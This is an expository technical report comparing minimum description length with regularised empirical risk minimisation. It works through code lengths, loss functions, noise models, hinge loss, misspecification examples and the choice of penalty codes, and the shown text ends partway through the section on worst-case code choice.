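# Minimum Description Length Compared with Regularised Empirical Risk Minimisation

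## The two methods and the quantities they minimise

Minimum description length (MDL) and regularised empirical risk minimisation both choose a predictive model from data by trading off how well the model fits against how complicated it is. MDL picks the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to encode the model and the data. Regularised empirical risk minimisation picks the model that minimises the sum of its loss on the training data and a weighted penalty for complexity. MDL grew out of information theory and the penalised sum out of statistics and machine learning, but in many problems they lead to the same formula. When the formulas differ, the difference matters to anyone who fits a model with a complexity penalty, because they have to choose a loss, a penalty, a weight for the penalty and a way to tune that weight.

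### Training error and error on new data

In the simplest setting, a learner has m training examples, each consisting of an input x (such as the colour and softness of a fruit) and a label y (tasty or not). From these it must produce a predictor h, a rule that assigns a label to any input. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, while the squared loss, used for numerical predictions, is the square of the difference between the predicted and true values. The average loss over the m examples is called the training error, or empirical risk. The learner wants to know the error on new data, which is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. The standard theory assumes that all examples, old and new, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The learner does not know this distribution, so it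 can compute the training error but not the error on new data.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data, using that average in place of the unknown expected loss. The method is very general. Vapnik (1991) pointed out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* that least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances of it.

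The weakness of ERM is overfitting, which *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) describes as choosing an overly complex model that fits the observed data very well but predicts future data very badly. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an extreme example in which half of all papayas are tasty, and colour and softness determine which ones. A predictor stores the sampled papayas, returns the stored label for each of them, and returns "not tasty" for every other papaya. Its training error is zero, the lowest possible, so ERM can select it, but its error on new data is one half. A more familiar example is a polynomial of degree n − 1, which can pass exactly through n points, noise included, and then miss the next point by a wide margin.

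One remedy for overfitting is to restrict the set of predictors before seeing the data. Another is to keep the set large and penalise complexity. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation combines the two. It arranges the predictors in nested sets of growing capacity, minimises the training error within each set, and selects the set with the smallest sum of training error and a bound on how far the true error may exceed the training error.

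Regularised ERM is the everyday form of the charge. The learner chooses the predictor h that minimises

Σ loss(h; xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · penalty(h)

where the sum runs over the training examples and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty can be almost anything that grows with complexity. Ridge regression uses the sum of the squared coefficients, and people who train neural networks know the same penalty as weight decay. For a decision tree, the section *Regularization* of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the number of splits. There λ has a concrete meaning: with squared loss, one more split pays for itself only if it lowers the summed squared error by at least λ.

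### Why a code length is a probability

MDL arrives at a similar sum from the problem of sending a message. Its premise, as Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, puts it, is that any regularity in data makes it possible to describe the data in fewer symbols than it takes to copy them out. The string 0001 repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 bits long, but a one-line program prints it. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin offer no such shortcut. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and far fewer short descriptions to go round, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the strings can shrink by more than k bits, whatever the code. For fair coin tosses, the chance of saving more than 20 bits is below one in a million. A large saving is therefore good evidence of a real pattern, provided that someone fixed the code before seeing the data. (After the fact one can always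 invent a code that writes the observed string as a single 1.)

MDL works with prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If a is coded as 0, b as 10 and c as 11, a receiver can split any encoded message into codewords without separators. If c were coded as 01 instead, 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

Short codewords are scarce in such a code, because each one rules out every longer string that begins with it. The Kraft inequality gives the exact budget. If the codewords have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

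2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this by considering tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, that stop as soon as they spell a codeword. A codeword of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), because no other codeword can end the tossing first. Only one codeword can come up, so these probabilities add to at most one. For the three-letter code above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so no codeword is left for a fourth letter.

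Every prefix code defines a probability distribution that gives each object the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of its codeword in bits, although the weights may sum to slightly less than 1. Conversely, for any distribution P there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(z) bits for the object z, rounded up to a whole number. MDL ignores the rounding, which adds at most one bit for an entire data set, and never builds the codewords, since only their lengths enter the calculation. A code length of ten bits therefore corresponds to a probability of 1/1024, and halving a probability adds one bit.

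A code for models is also a prior, a set of weights π(h) = 2^(−L(h)) on the models that sum to at most one. These weights need not represent beliefs, although the word "prior" usually suggests them. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, base their whole analysis on such weights without assuming that a true predictor was drawn from them. In his tutorial, Grünwald defends preferring short descriptions as a good strategy when samples are small, and rejects the interpretation that simple models are more likely to be true.

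Even with infinitely many models, the weights can sum to no more than one. A positive whole number k, such as the degree of a polynomial, can be encoded as about log₂ k zeros, then a 1, then k itself in about log₂ k binary digits. This takes about 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. The corresponding weights, 1/(2k²), sum to less than one over all k.

### The two-part code

Jorma Rissanen coined the name MDL in his 1978 paper *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*, which also introduced the two-part code, as Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, recount. A two-part code first states a model h and then states the data with the model's help. MDL picks the h that minimises

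L(h) + L(data | h)

If h is a probability distribution over possible data, the correspondence between codes and probabilities gives the data part of the message a length of −log₂ P(data | h). If the data do come from h, no other code has a shorter expected length. This length is also familiar in statistics as log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. In base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, and one with probability 0 has an infinite loss. For independent examples, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so the length of the data part is the log-loss summed over the training set.

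In a prediction problem the sender and the receiver both have the inputs already, so the message has to convey only the labels. Writing the model's length as −log₂ π(h), two-part MDL minimises

Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, h) + (−log₂ π(h))

The MDL objective has the same form as the regularised ERM objective, with log-loss as the loss, the model's code length as the penalty, and λ equal to 1. Zhu and Srebro therefore describe their MDL rule as a form of regularised ERM. Grünwald and Roos likewise write MDL estimators of continuous parameters as penalised maximum likelihood, which also minimises the sum of log-loss and a penalty.

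Grünwald's book lists "MDL is just two-part coding" among the myths about the subject, because modern MDL also uses other universal codes (single codes that compress nearly as well as the best model in a set). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the name MDL for a different rule, which minimises the training error plus the square root of a fraction. The numerator is the description length plus a confidence term, and the denominator is twice the sample size. This rule is structural risk minimisation applied to a code for predictors, and it does not in general pick the shortest total description.

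### Units, and what λ multiplies

In regularised ERM the loss and the penalty typically have different units, and *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives this as the reason for including λ. For a decision tree that predicts house prices in dollars, with squared-error loss and a penalty on the number of splits, λ is measured in squared dollars per split. Re-entering the prices in thousands of dollars divides every squared error by a million, so λ must also be divided by a million to get the same tree. The formula does not determine λ, so its value has to come from prior knowledge, experience with similar problems, or cross-validation (repeatedly fitting on part of the data and scoring on the rest).

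In two-part MDL, the model and the data are both encoded in bits of the same message, so their lengths can be added without a weighting factor. Choosing the code for models still requires judgement, because a different code gives the same models different lengths.

One can still add a multiplier to the MDL formula. This report follows the convention of Zhu and Srebro, in which the strength λ multiplies the model's code length and the data term is a sum over all m examples, in bits.

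(log-loss summed over the m examples, in bits) + λ · L(h)

Plain two-part MDL is λ = 1. Many papers and programs average the loss instead of summing it; Vapnik's formula for weight decay is an example. Dividing the whole expression by m leaves the ranking of models unchanged and gives

(average log-loss, in bits) + (λ/m) · L(h)

so a weight on the penalty in the averaged form has to be multiplied by m to recover λ. With 1,000 examples, plain MDL corresponds to a weight of 0.001. If the loss uses natural logarithms while the penalty stays in bits, a further factor of ln 2, about 0.693, comes in and the weight becomes 0.000693. A weight of 0.01 in the averaged form may look like very light regularisation, but at this sample size, with both terms in bits, it means λ = 10.

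At a fixed sample size m, converting between a summed and an averaged loss only rescales the objective, but the choice matters when m changes. With a summed loss and a fixed λ, the data increasingly outweigh the penalty as m grows. The balance stays the same if the loss is averaged and the penalty weight is fixed, which is equivalent to increasing λ in proportion to m in the summed form.

The textbook illustrates the difference with a learner that estimates one number under squared loss, with a squared penalty for distance from a default value. In the summed form, a weight of 10 has the same effect as adding ten imaginary examples equal to the default. These make up half of the evidence when there are ten real examples and about 1% when there are a thousand. In the per-example form, the estimate is a fixed mixture of the default and the data average, however many examples there are. The summed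 form suits independent examples, because enough of them should outweigh any default. According to the textbook, the per-example form may be appropriate if the whole data set might be misleading.

### Two classifiers for a thousand labels

Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels to predict and two classifiers to choose from. Classifier A takes 20 bits to state and gets 100 of the labels wrong. Classifier B takes 120 bits and gets 70 wrong. Copying out the labels without a model would take 1,000 bits.

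ERM without a penalty chooses B, which makes fewer errors. If model length also counts, errors must again be compared with bits, because B makes 30 fewer errors but its model is 100 bits longer. B is the better choice only if one bit counts for less than 0.3 errors, and the error counts do not determine that rate. MDL avoids this problem by converting the errors into bits.

To describe labels using a classifier, MDL needs a code for corrections. The receiver can run the classifier on the inputs, but then needs to know which outputs to flip. The sender can state the number of errors, k, and then the position of the actual error pattern in a numbered list of all patterns with k errors among m labels. The list contains "m choose k" patterns, so the position takes log₂(m choose k) bits, which is the data term that Zhu and Srebro use. Grünwald's book uses the same method to encode a string of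 10,000 bits with exactly four times as many 0s as 1s, and the position takes fewer than 7,213 bits.

A simpler formula comes close to it:

m · H(k/m), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy. The approximation exceeds the exact figure by at most log₂(m + 1), which is just under 10 bits for 1,000 labels. The approximation also equals the total log-loss of a model that gives the classifier's output a probability of 1 − k/m on every example. Since H has the same value at an error rate of 0.9 as at 0.1, Zhu and Srebro allow only classifiers that get at most half of the training labels wrong.

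A has an error rate of 0.1. Encoding each error takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, and each correct label takes about 0.15 bits, so 100 errors and 900 correct labels take 469.0 bits in total. B has an error rate of 0.07. Each error takes more bits, about 3.84, because B assigns errors a lower probability, but B makes fewer errors and each correct label takes fewer bits, about 0.10. The total for B is 365.9 bits.

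| Classifier | Model, bits | Errors | Data given model, bits | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 469.0 | 489.0 |
| B | 120 | 70 | 365.9 | 485.9 |

Plain two-part MDL selects B by about 3 bits. The exact binomial lengths give totals of 484.4 bits for A and 481.6 for B, so the choice does not depend on the approximation. Stating k with a fixed-length code adds about 10 bits to both totals. Both classifiers save more than 500 bits compared with a plain copy of the labels, so both have almost certainly found a real pattern. The choice between them is much less certain. Prior times likelihood is about eight times as large for B as for A, and a code that used four more bits for B would reverse the choice.

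### Misspecification

The code for corrections treats all of a classifier's outputs as equally reliable. As a probability model, classifier A with its code says that each label agrees with A's output with probability 0.9, whatever the input. Real errors are rarely spread so evenly. A classifier may be almost always right on clear cases but close to guessing on a hard group. In that case, neither A nor B describes how the labels arose, whatever error rate is used. A set of probability distributions is misspecified when it does not contain the distribution that generated the data.

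A misspecified set can still contain useful predictors. Classifier B may be the best one available even if its errors cluster. Grünwald's tutorial gives naive Bayes spam filters and hidden Markov models of speech as examples of models that are evidently wrong but work well. Rissanen went further and held that one should never assume that a particular kind of distribution generated the data. The two-part rule fits this view because one can compute and compare total lengths without any such assumption.

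It is less clear whether the shortest total description also gives a low error on new data. The data code −log₂ P was justified by having the shortest expected length if the data come from P, but no model in a misspecified set meets that condition. Minimising this code length also commits the learner to a code that fits only one way of spreading errors over the inputs, an assumption that minimising the zero-one loss does not require. Grünwald and Roos report that unmodified MDL can behave sub-optimally when all the models under consideration are wrong but some are useful.

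## Choosing a loss that can be turned into a code

MDL's data term is a log-loss because it has to be a number of bits that some code could use to encode the labels. In neural network training, the same quantity is called cross-entropy. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats it directly as a code length, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Regularised ERM has no such requirement, so its data term can be a count of mistakes, a sum of money or any other quantity to be minimised.

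The Kraft inequality, applied to the possible labels for a given input, shows which losses MDL excludes. It requires the sum of 2^(−code length) over the labels to be at most 1. Zero-one loss, taken as a number of bits, gives the predicted label 0 bits and the other label 1 bit, so the sum is 1 + 1/2, which is over the limit. A zero-bit codeword contributes 1 to the sum by itself, so a code can include one only if no other label is possible. A classifier that outputs only a label also lacks the probability needed to compute a code length.

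Log-loss and zero-one loss can score the same predictions very differently. Suppose two models both get a binary label wrong, but the first gave the true label a probability of 0.49 and the second gave it 0.001. The zero-one loss is 1 for both, while the log-loss is 1.03 bits for the first and 9.97 bits for the second. Grünwald, in *Follow-up on Cherkassky’s Comments*, warns that log-loss behaves "entirely differently" from zero-one loss.

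Log-loss can also be justified without appealing to coding. A loss is proper if forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting the probabilities they believe, and local if it depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), log-loss is the only loss with both properties, up to a change of scale and an added constant. This requires at least three possible outcomes, because with two, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every loss is local. These properties are a good reason to score forecasts by log-loss, but they matter little to someone who has to act on the forecasts and whose mistakes cost money.

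### From a loss to a distribution

A learner who cares about a different loss can often build a code around it. The method gives each label a probability that falls exponentially with its loss:

P(y | x, h) = exp(−β · loss(h; x, y)) / Z(β)

The learner chooses the positive constant β. Z(β) is the sum of exp(−β · loss) over all possible labels, or an integral if the labels are real numbers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking minus the natural logarithm gives the code length in nats:

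−ln P(y | x, h) = β · loss(h; x, y) + ln Z(β)

When Z is the same for every prediction, as it is for three very common losses, the code length is β times the loss plus a constant.

With squared loss, the formula gives a Gaussian distribution centred on the prediction. Moving the prediction slides the bell curve along without changing the area under it, so Z stays the same. If the variance is σ², then β = 1/(2σ²). With absolute loss, the formula gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the prediction and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its scale b is 1/β. (For real-valued labels these are densities, and an actual code has to record the labels to some fixed precision. That adds the same number of bits for every model.)

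With zero-one loss and two labels, every prediction has loss 0 on one label and 1 on the other, so Z = 1 + exp(−β) for every prediction. The resulting distribution flips the classifier's output with the same probability θ for every input, where β = ln((1 − θ)/θ). Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, point out that assuming this kind of noise is the exact counterpart of assuming Gaussian noise in regression. To find out how standard the conversion is, they described a set of classifiers to three "professing Bayesians" and asked how they would proceed, and all three chose it.

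The correction code for classifiers A and B uses the same distribution, with θ set to each classifier's own training error rate. For decision trees, some authors estimate a separate error rate in each leaf. As Grünwald and Langford note, trees of unlimited depth can then represent almost any dependence of the label on the input. This largely avoids misspecification, but the set of models is much larger, and learning may require far more data.

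### β as an exchange rate

When Z does not depend on the prediction, the total description length in bits is

(β / ln 2) · Σ loss + m · log₂ Z(β) + L(h)

For a fixed β, the middle term is the same for every model and cannot affect the choice. Multiplying the other two terms by ln 2/β gives

Σ loss + (ln 2/β) · L(h)

This is regularised ERM with the model's code length as the penalty and ln 2/β as its weight. Conversely, minimising a loss plus w times the model's code length selects the same model as MDL with β = ln 2/w. Plain MDL therefore avoids the choice of a weight only if the models already come with probabilities. A learner who starts from some other loss has to choose β, which determines how much loss is equivalent to one bit. Fixing λ = 1 does not remove this choice, because doubling λ has the same effect on the chosen model as halving β.

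| Loss | Distribution | β | Reduction in loss that pays for one more bit of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Gaussian, variance σ² | 1/(2σ²) | 1.39 σ² |
| Absolute | Laplace, scale b | 1/b | 0.69 b |
| Zero-one, two labels | Flip with probability θ | ln((1 − θ)/θ) | 1/log₂((1 − θ)/θ) errors |

The choice between classifiers A and B can depend on this rate. B's model takes 100 more bits to encode than A's, but B makes 30 fewer errors, so MDL selects B only if an error takes over 3.33 bits more to encode than a correct label. With θ fixed at 0.07 for both classifiers, the difference is 3.73 bits and MDL selects B. With θ fixed at 0.1, it is 3.17 bits and MDL selects A. The selection changes at a θ of about 0.09. According to Grünwald and Langford, Rissanen considered the single value θ = 1/3 in 1989. At that value an error takes exactly one extra bit, and A's total code length is 70 bits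 shorter than B's.

In regression, the assumed noise variance also determines how many bits a given reduction in loss saves. Suppose that a longer model lowers the summed squared error by 40 and takes 30 more bits to state. If σ = 1, the lower error saves 28.9 bits, so MDL selects the shorter model. If σ = 0.9, it saves 35.6 bits, so MDL selects the longer one. When σ comes from a measurement, such as the known precision of an instrument, the problem determines the conversion from squared error to bits. Often σ is not measured, and Grünwald and Langford remark that people commonly assume normal noise because least squares is convenient, even where the noise is not normal. In that case σ is a tuning parameter.

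The learner can also estimate β from the data, as the correction code does when the sender states the number of errors, although this can give a poor rate if the model is misspecified. When β is estimated, the formula must keep the term m · log₂ Z(β), because without it, choosing β = 0 would minimise β · Σ loss and give every data set a length of zero.

### Hinge loss

Support vector machines (SVMs) use a loss for which Z is not constant. An SVM gives each input a score s and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of s. The loss, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y·s), where y is the true label. It is zero if the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise it grows linearly as y·s decreases.

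With β = 1 and a score of 0, the hinge loss is 1 for both labels, and the sum of exp(−loss) over the two labels is 2/e, about 0.74. At a score of 1, the label +1 has a loss of 0 and the label −1 has a loss of 2, so the sum is 1 + exp(−2), about 1.14. As the score rises from 0, the sum passes 1 at about 0.82, peaks when the score is 1, and then falls back towards 1. Raw hinge losses are therefore not code lengths. They are too short for any prefix code at scores beyond about 0.82 in either direction, and longer than necessary near 0.

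Adding a constant to every loss restores the Kraft inequality. The constant has to cover the worst case, so it is ln(1 + exp(−2)), which is 0.127 nats or 0.18 bits per label. *Bayesian Methods for Support Vector Machines* (Sollich, 2002) uses the same correction as a factor 1/(1 + exp(−2C)), where C is the SVM's multiplier on the hinge loss and corresponds to β. Since the constant is the same for every classifier, it does not change the SVM's solution.

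The code is now valid but inefficient. At a score of 0 it uses 1.63 bits for either label, although copying the label takes 1 bit. At a very high score it still uses 0.18 bits for the predicted label, where an efficient code would use almost none. These totals are suitable for ranking SVMs at one value of C, but not for comparing an SVM with a plain copy of the labels or with a logistic model, because part of the difference comes from the unused codewords.

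Dividing by the actual sum at each score removes the waste, but the added term ln Z then varies with the score, and the data term stops being hinge loss. For scores between −1 and 1, the division gives

P(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2C·y·s))

which is the formula for logistic regression. Sollich wanted the ordinary SVM to remain the exact solution, and so normalised the whole joint model of inputs, labels and score functions at once. In the resulting model, the prior on score functions depends on the number of examples, and inputs are rarer where the score lies between −1 and 1. A code for the labels alone should not need an assumption about where the inputs fall.

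Some Bayesian work accepts the missing normalisation. *Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) describes an approach that uses the product of exp(−2 · hinge loss) over the examples as a pseudo-likelihood, so called because it does not sum to one over the labels. The most probable coefficients are then those of the SVM. Leaving out the normalisation is harmless when C is fixed. Sollich argues that normalisation becomes crucial when one uses the probability of the data to tune C, for the same reason that m · log₂ Z(β) has to stay in the formula when β varies.

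*An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) shows that for a large class of losses based on the product y·s, the derivative is a weighted version of the derivative of a log-likelihood. Hinge loss is outside this class because it has no derivative at y·s = 1.

### Unequal costs and rankings

Suppose a screening test classifies patients as ill or healthy, with a loss of 10 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm. The normaliser Z is 1 + exp(−10β) for a patient classified as healthy and 1 + exp(−β) for one classified as ill. With β = 1, normalising adds 0.313 nats to every "ill" classification and almost nothing to a "healthy" one. A correct diagnosis of illness now has a loss of 0.313 and a false alarm has a loss of 1.313, so the learner no longer minimises the stated losses.

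The distribution is also implausible. It gives a patient classified as healthy a probability of about 1 in 22,000 of being ill, and that number comes entirely from the loss assigned to a missed illness. Exponentiating the loss makes an error's probability depend on how bad the error is, although severity and frequency are separate facts. The problem is less visible when all errors have the same loss, because the one free parameter, β, can at least match the overall error rate.

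Ranking objectives pose a different problem because they compare examples with each other. A common one is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that the scores put in the wrong order. With 100 positives and 900 negatives there are 90,000 such pairs, but the message has to convey only 1,000 labels. Assigning a separate code length to every pair would count each label many times and make the data term far too large relative to the model's length. One can instead exponentiate the loss of the whole list of labels, but the result does not split into a sum over examples and gives no probability for a single new label. Regularised ERM can use a ranking objective as it stands, although the optimisation may be hard.

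### Learning a distribution first and applying the loss afterwards

In 1999 the statistician Philip Dawid criticised coding-based inference for its treatment of loss functions. Wallace and Dowe, who work on minimum message length, a close relative of MDL, replied in *Rejoinder* that this supposed weakness is "an illusion". They separate prediction from decision. A coding method learns a probability distribution over future data, and the user may then apply any loss to that distribution and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

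In the screening test, the learner fits the probability p of illness by minimising log-loss. Classifying a patient as healthy has an expected loss of 10p, and classifying the patient as ill has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best rule is to answer "ill" whenever p exceeds 1/11. If the losses change, the learner can change the threshold without refitting the model. If the learned distribution is the true one, this procedure gives the best possible decision for every loss.

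The argument is weaker when the set of models is misspecified. Minimising log-loss then selects the distribution in the set that compresses the data best overall, but that distribution may be badly wrong in the features that matter for the decision.

Grünwald and van Ommen give the example of the mean and the median in the supplementary material of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Among constant predictions, the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error. Suppose a delay is 0 days in 60% of cases and 10 days in the rest, and the inputs carry no information about it. The mean is 4 days and the median is 0. Fitting a Gaussian by log-loss gives a centre of 4, whatever the variance. A Gaussian's mean and median are equal, so the prediction that minimises expected absolute error under the fitted Gaussian is also 4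 days. Its actual expected absolute error is 4.8 days, compared with 4.0 days for always predicting 0.

More data does not help, because the Gaussian centred on 4 is the best Gaussian by log-loss. A Laplace distribution would have given the median, which is the wrong answer for squared error. Skewed data and Gaussian models are both common, so this failure is common too. The remedy is to use a set of distributions that can represent the skew, or to choose the distribution to suit the loss.

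### Three classifiers and their mixture

Classification offers a more surprising example, which depends on a measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution P to a model Q is

D(P‖Q) = expected value under P of [log₂ P(y | x) − log₂ Q(y | x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits per label that the code for Q uses when the labels come from P. It is zero if Q matches P and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. Its log₂ P term does not depend on Q, so the model with the smallest divergence also has the lowest expected log-loss on new data.

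For single classifiers with a flip probability, Grünwald and Langford show that the divergence at the best value of θ equals the binary entropy of the classifier's error rate minus a constant. Entropy rises with the error rate up to one half, so the closest distribution belongs to the classifier with the fewest errors. Two-part MDL can still fail to find that classifier, however much data it has. If the set also includes mixtures, which are weighted averages of the distributions, the closest distribution need not have the lowest error rate. Mixtures are still worth including because Wallace and Dowe themselves recommend averaging over models for prediction, and because some theorems show that two-part MDL approaches the closest distribution if the set contains all its mixtures.

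The example from Grünwald and Langford has three binary features and three classifiers, each of which outputs the value of one feature. A fair coin flip determines the label. One feature, chosen uniformly at random, is set equal to the label, and the other two both take the value of a second fair coin flip. Each classifier is right when its feature is chosen and half the time otherwise, so each has an error rate of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

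Half the time, the second coin matches the label and all three features are right. Otherwise, two features are wrong and the third is right. The closest mixture gives each classifier a weight of one third and a flip probability of zero. When the features agree, this mixture gives the correct label a probability of 1. When they disagree, it gives a probability of 2/3 to the majority value, which is always wrong.

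| Case | Chance | One classifier, θ = 1/3: bits | One classifier: error rate | Mixture: bits | Mixture: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three features agree | 1/2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two against one | 1/2 | 1.25 | 2/3 | 1.58 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 1/3 | 0.79 | 1/2 |

The mixture needs fewer bits per label than any single classifier but makes more errors, doing no better than guessing. It saves many bits on the easy half of the cases, which outweighs a moderate loss on the hard half, whereas zero-one loss gives no credit for certainty. Applying zero-one loss after learning the distribution does not help, because the mixture gives the majority value the higher probability. A rule outside the set would make no errors if it followed the odd one out whenever the features disagree, because that feature is always right.

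This exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but it shows that enlarging a misspecified set and then finding the best distribution in it by log-loss can raise the classification error from 1/3 to 1/2. Minimising zero-one loss over the three original classifiers would have kept the error at 1/3.

### Extensions of MDL to general losses

Andrew Barron in 1990 and Kenji Yamanishi in 1998 kept the code for models but replaced the log-loss, modifying the two-part rule to cover general losses, including zero-one loss. Grünwald and Langford report that both proved their methods consistent, meaning that the error converges to the lowest available in the set. An earlier paper by Yamanishi, *The Minimum L-Complexity Algorithm and Its Applications to Learning Non-Parametric Rules*, presents its method as both an extension of MDL and a close relative of Vapnik's structural risk minimisation,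 so the question of which family such methods belong to is old. A fair test for counting a method as MDL is whether a receiver could recover the labels from a message of the length that the method minimises.

Yamanishi's extended stochastic complexity replaces the search for one best model with an average over all of them. Gotoh, Matsushima and Hirasawa (1999), in *Almost Sure and Mean Convergence of Extended Stochastic Complexity*, write it as an integral over continuous parameters. For a countable set of models, with β as the multiplier on the loss, it becomes

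−(1/β) · ln Σ π(h) · exp(−β · total loss of h)

where the sum runs over the models. With log-loss in nats and β = 1, this is the length of the data under a Bayesian mixture code, and it passes the test. With other losses it is an amount of loss, and in general no message has that length. It is nevertheless close to a penalised sum. The sum over models is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the extended complexity is at most

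total loss of h + (ln 2/β) · L(h)

for every h, and this is the regularised ERM objective from the exchange-rate calculation. For smooth losses and models with k continuous parameters, Gotoh and colleagues found that the extended complexity exceeds the lowest total loss by about (k/2β) · ln m for large m. Each parameter therefore costs about ln m/(2β) in units of loss, and β sets the price here too. Their result does not require the true distribution to be in the set.

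The justification for extended stochastic complexity has moved from compression to prediction. Yamanishi (1999), in *Extended Stochastic Complexity and Minimax Relative Loss Analysis*, considers a learner who predicts labels one at a time and wants to minimise the worst-case gap in cumulative loss to the best predictor in the set. The cumulative loss of the optimal strategy approaches the extended stochastic complexity, which gives a guarantee about prediction without using a code for the labels.

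The conversion through exp(−β · loss) is called entropification and goes back to Grünwald (1999), in *Viewing All Models as "Probabilistic"*. When Z is constant, a learner can carry it out, and the result is ordinary MDL with a particular noise distribution. Grünwald and Mehta (2017), in *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian–Rademacher–Shtarkov–MDL Complexity*, use a version that works for any bounded loss. They multiply the true density of the data by exp(−η · excess loss), where the excess is measured against the best predictor in the set and η takes the place of β, and then normalise. No learner could compute this distribution, because it depends on the unknown true density, but Grünwald and Mehta use it in proofs to bound the excess error of a predictor on new data by a code length, even when the loss has nothing to do with coding. They also point out that ERM without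 a penalty can reach the best rates without knowing the right η, while penalised and Bayesian methods have to set η to suit the problem.

A Gibbs posterior is the version that people actually compute. It gives each model a weight proportional to

π(h) · exp(−η · total loss of h)

and makes no attempt to normalise over the labels. Taking minus the logarithm and dividing by η shows that the model with the largest weight minimises the total loss plus (ln 2/η) · L(h). Picking that model is regularised ERM exactly. For squared and absolute loss, Grünwald and van Ommen note that the same weights also arise from a Gaussian or a Laplace likelihood raised to a power, so the calculation is identical and only its interpretation differs.

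With absolute loss chosen in advance and a suitable η, a Gibbs posterior finds the best predictor by absolute error in the delay example, where the Gaussian model fails. Grünwald and van Ommen know of no single construction that is sure to find both the best squared-error predictor and the best absolute-error predictor when the two differ, and they list this as an open problem. The right η depends on the unknown distribution, so the learner has to estimate η or try several values and score the results on held-out data. Any loss can be used for the scoring.

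For hinge loss or unequal costs, then, a Gibbs posterior and Yamanishi's complexity fail the test because they are penalised or averaged forms of ERM whose penalty happens to be a code length. Grünwald would still consider the code essential. Grünwald's *Follow-up* argues that a code for the hypotheses, chosen before the data are seen, gives bounds on prediction error for zero-one loss as well as for log-loss. These bounds hold even if the code reflects a bad guess about which hypotheses will do well, but they are then weaker because the hypothesis that fits the data has a long codeword.

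## Choosing a penalty that corresponds to a code

The penalty in regularised ERM can be any function of the model, whereas in MDL it must be the length of a codeword for the model. The codeword lengths for all the models must therefore together satisfy the Kraft inequality. Many codes satisfy it, and they can penalise the same model very differently.

### How much freedom the Kraft inequality leaves

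Suppose a regression can use any subset of 20 input variables. One analyst encodes the subset with one bit per variable, which takes 20 bits for every subset. Another uses a code that Grünwald and Roos suggest, encoding first the number of variables in the subset and then which subset of that size it is. There are 21 possible sizes, so the size takes 4.4 bits. There are 190 possible pairs of variables, so encoding a pair takes 12.0 bits in total. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten, so encoding one of those takes 21.9 bits in total.

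If the ten-variable model makes the data part of the message 5 bits shorter than the two-variable model does, the first analyst selects the ten-variable model and the second does not. This ignores the bits needed to state the coefficients, which are discussed below. Both analysts use two-part MDL with λ = 1. According to Grünwald and Roos, the second analyst hopes that a few variables are enough for reasonably good predictions.

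For a finite set of models, the Kraft inequality does not restrict the selection. Suppose a penalty, measured in bits, gives weights 2^(−penalty) that add up to 8. Adding 3 bits to every penalty reduces the sum to 1 without changing which model has the lowest total. As with the hinge loss, the constant matters only when comparing these models with something outside the set.

With infinitely many models, the sum of the weights can be infinite, and adding a constant to the penalty cannot make it finite. The code for whole numbers uses 2 log₂ k + 1 bits for the number k. Multiplying these lengths by 0.6 keeps the sum finite, but halving them makes the weights shrink only as fast as 1/k, so the sum is infinite. The sum is also infinite if the penalty levels off at some maximum, because infinitely many models then have weights above the same positive number.

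The choice of code matters most for small samples, because the data increasingly outweigh any fixed code as m grows.

### Choosing a code by its worst case

MDL narrows the choice by considering the worst case. For each possible data set, the learner compares the length of the message with the length it would have if the sender used the best-fitting model and did not have to specify which model that was. The difference is the regret, and the learner prefers the code whose largest regret is smallest.

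If each of nine models gets a codeword of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, the regret of a two-part code is at most 3.17 bits. If the learner instead gives a favourite model a 1-bit codeword, the other eight need 4 bits each. This saves 2.17 bits when the favourite fits best and adds 0.83 bits when another model does.

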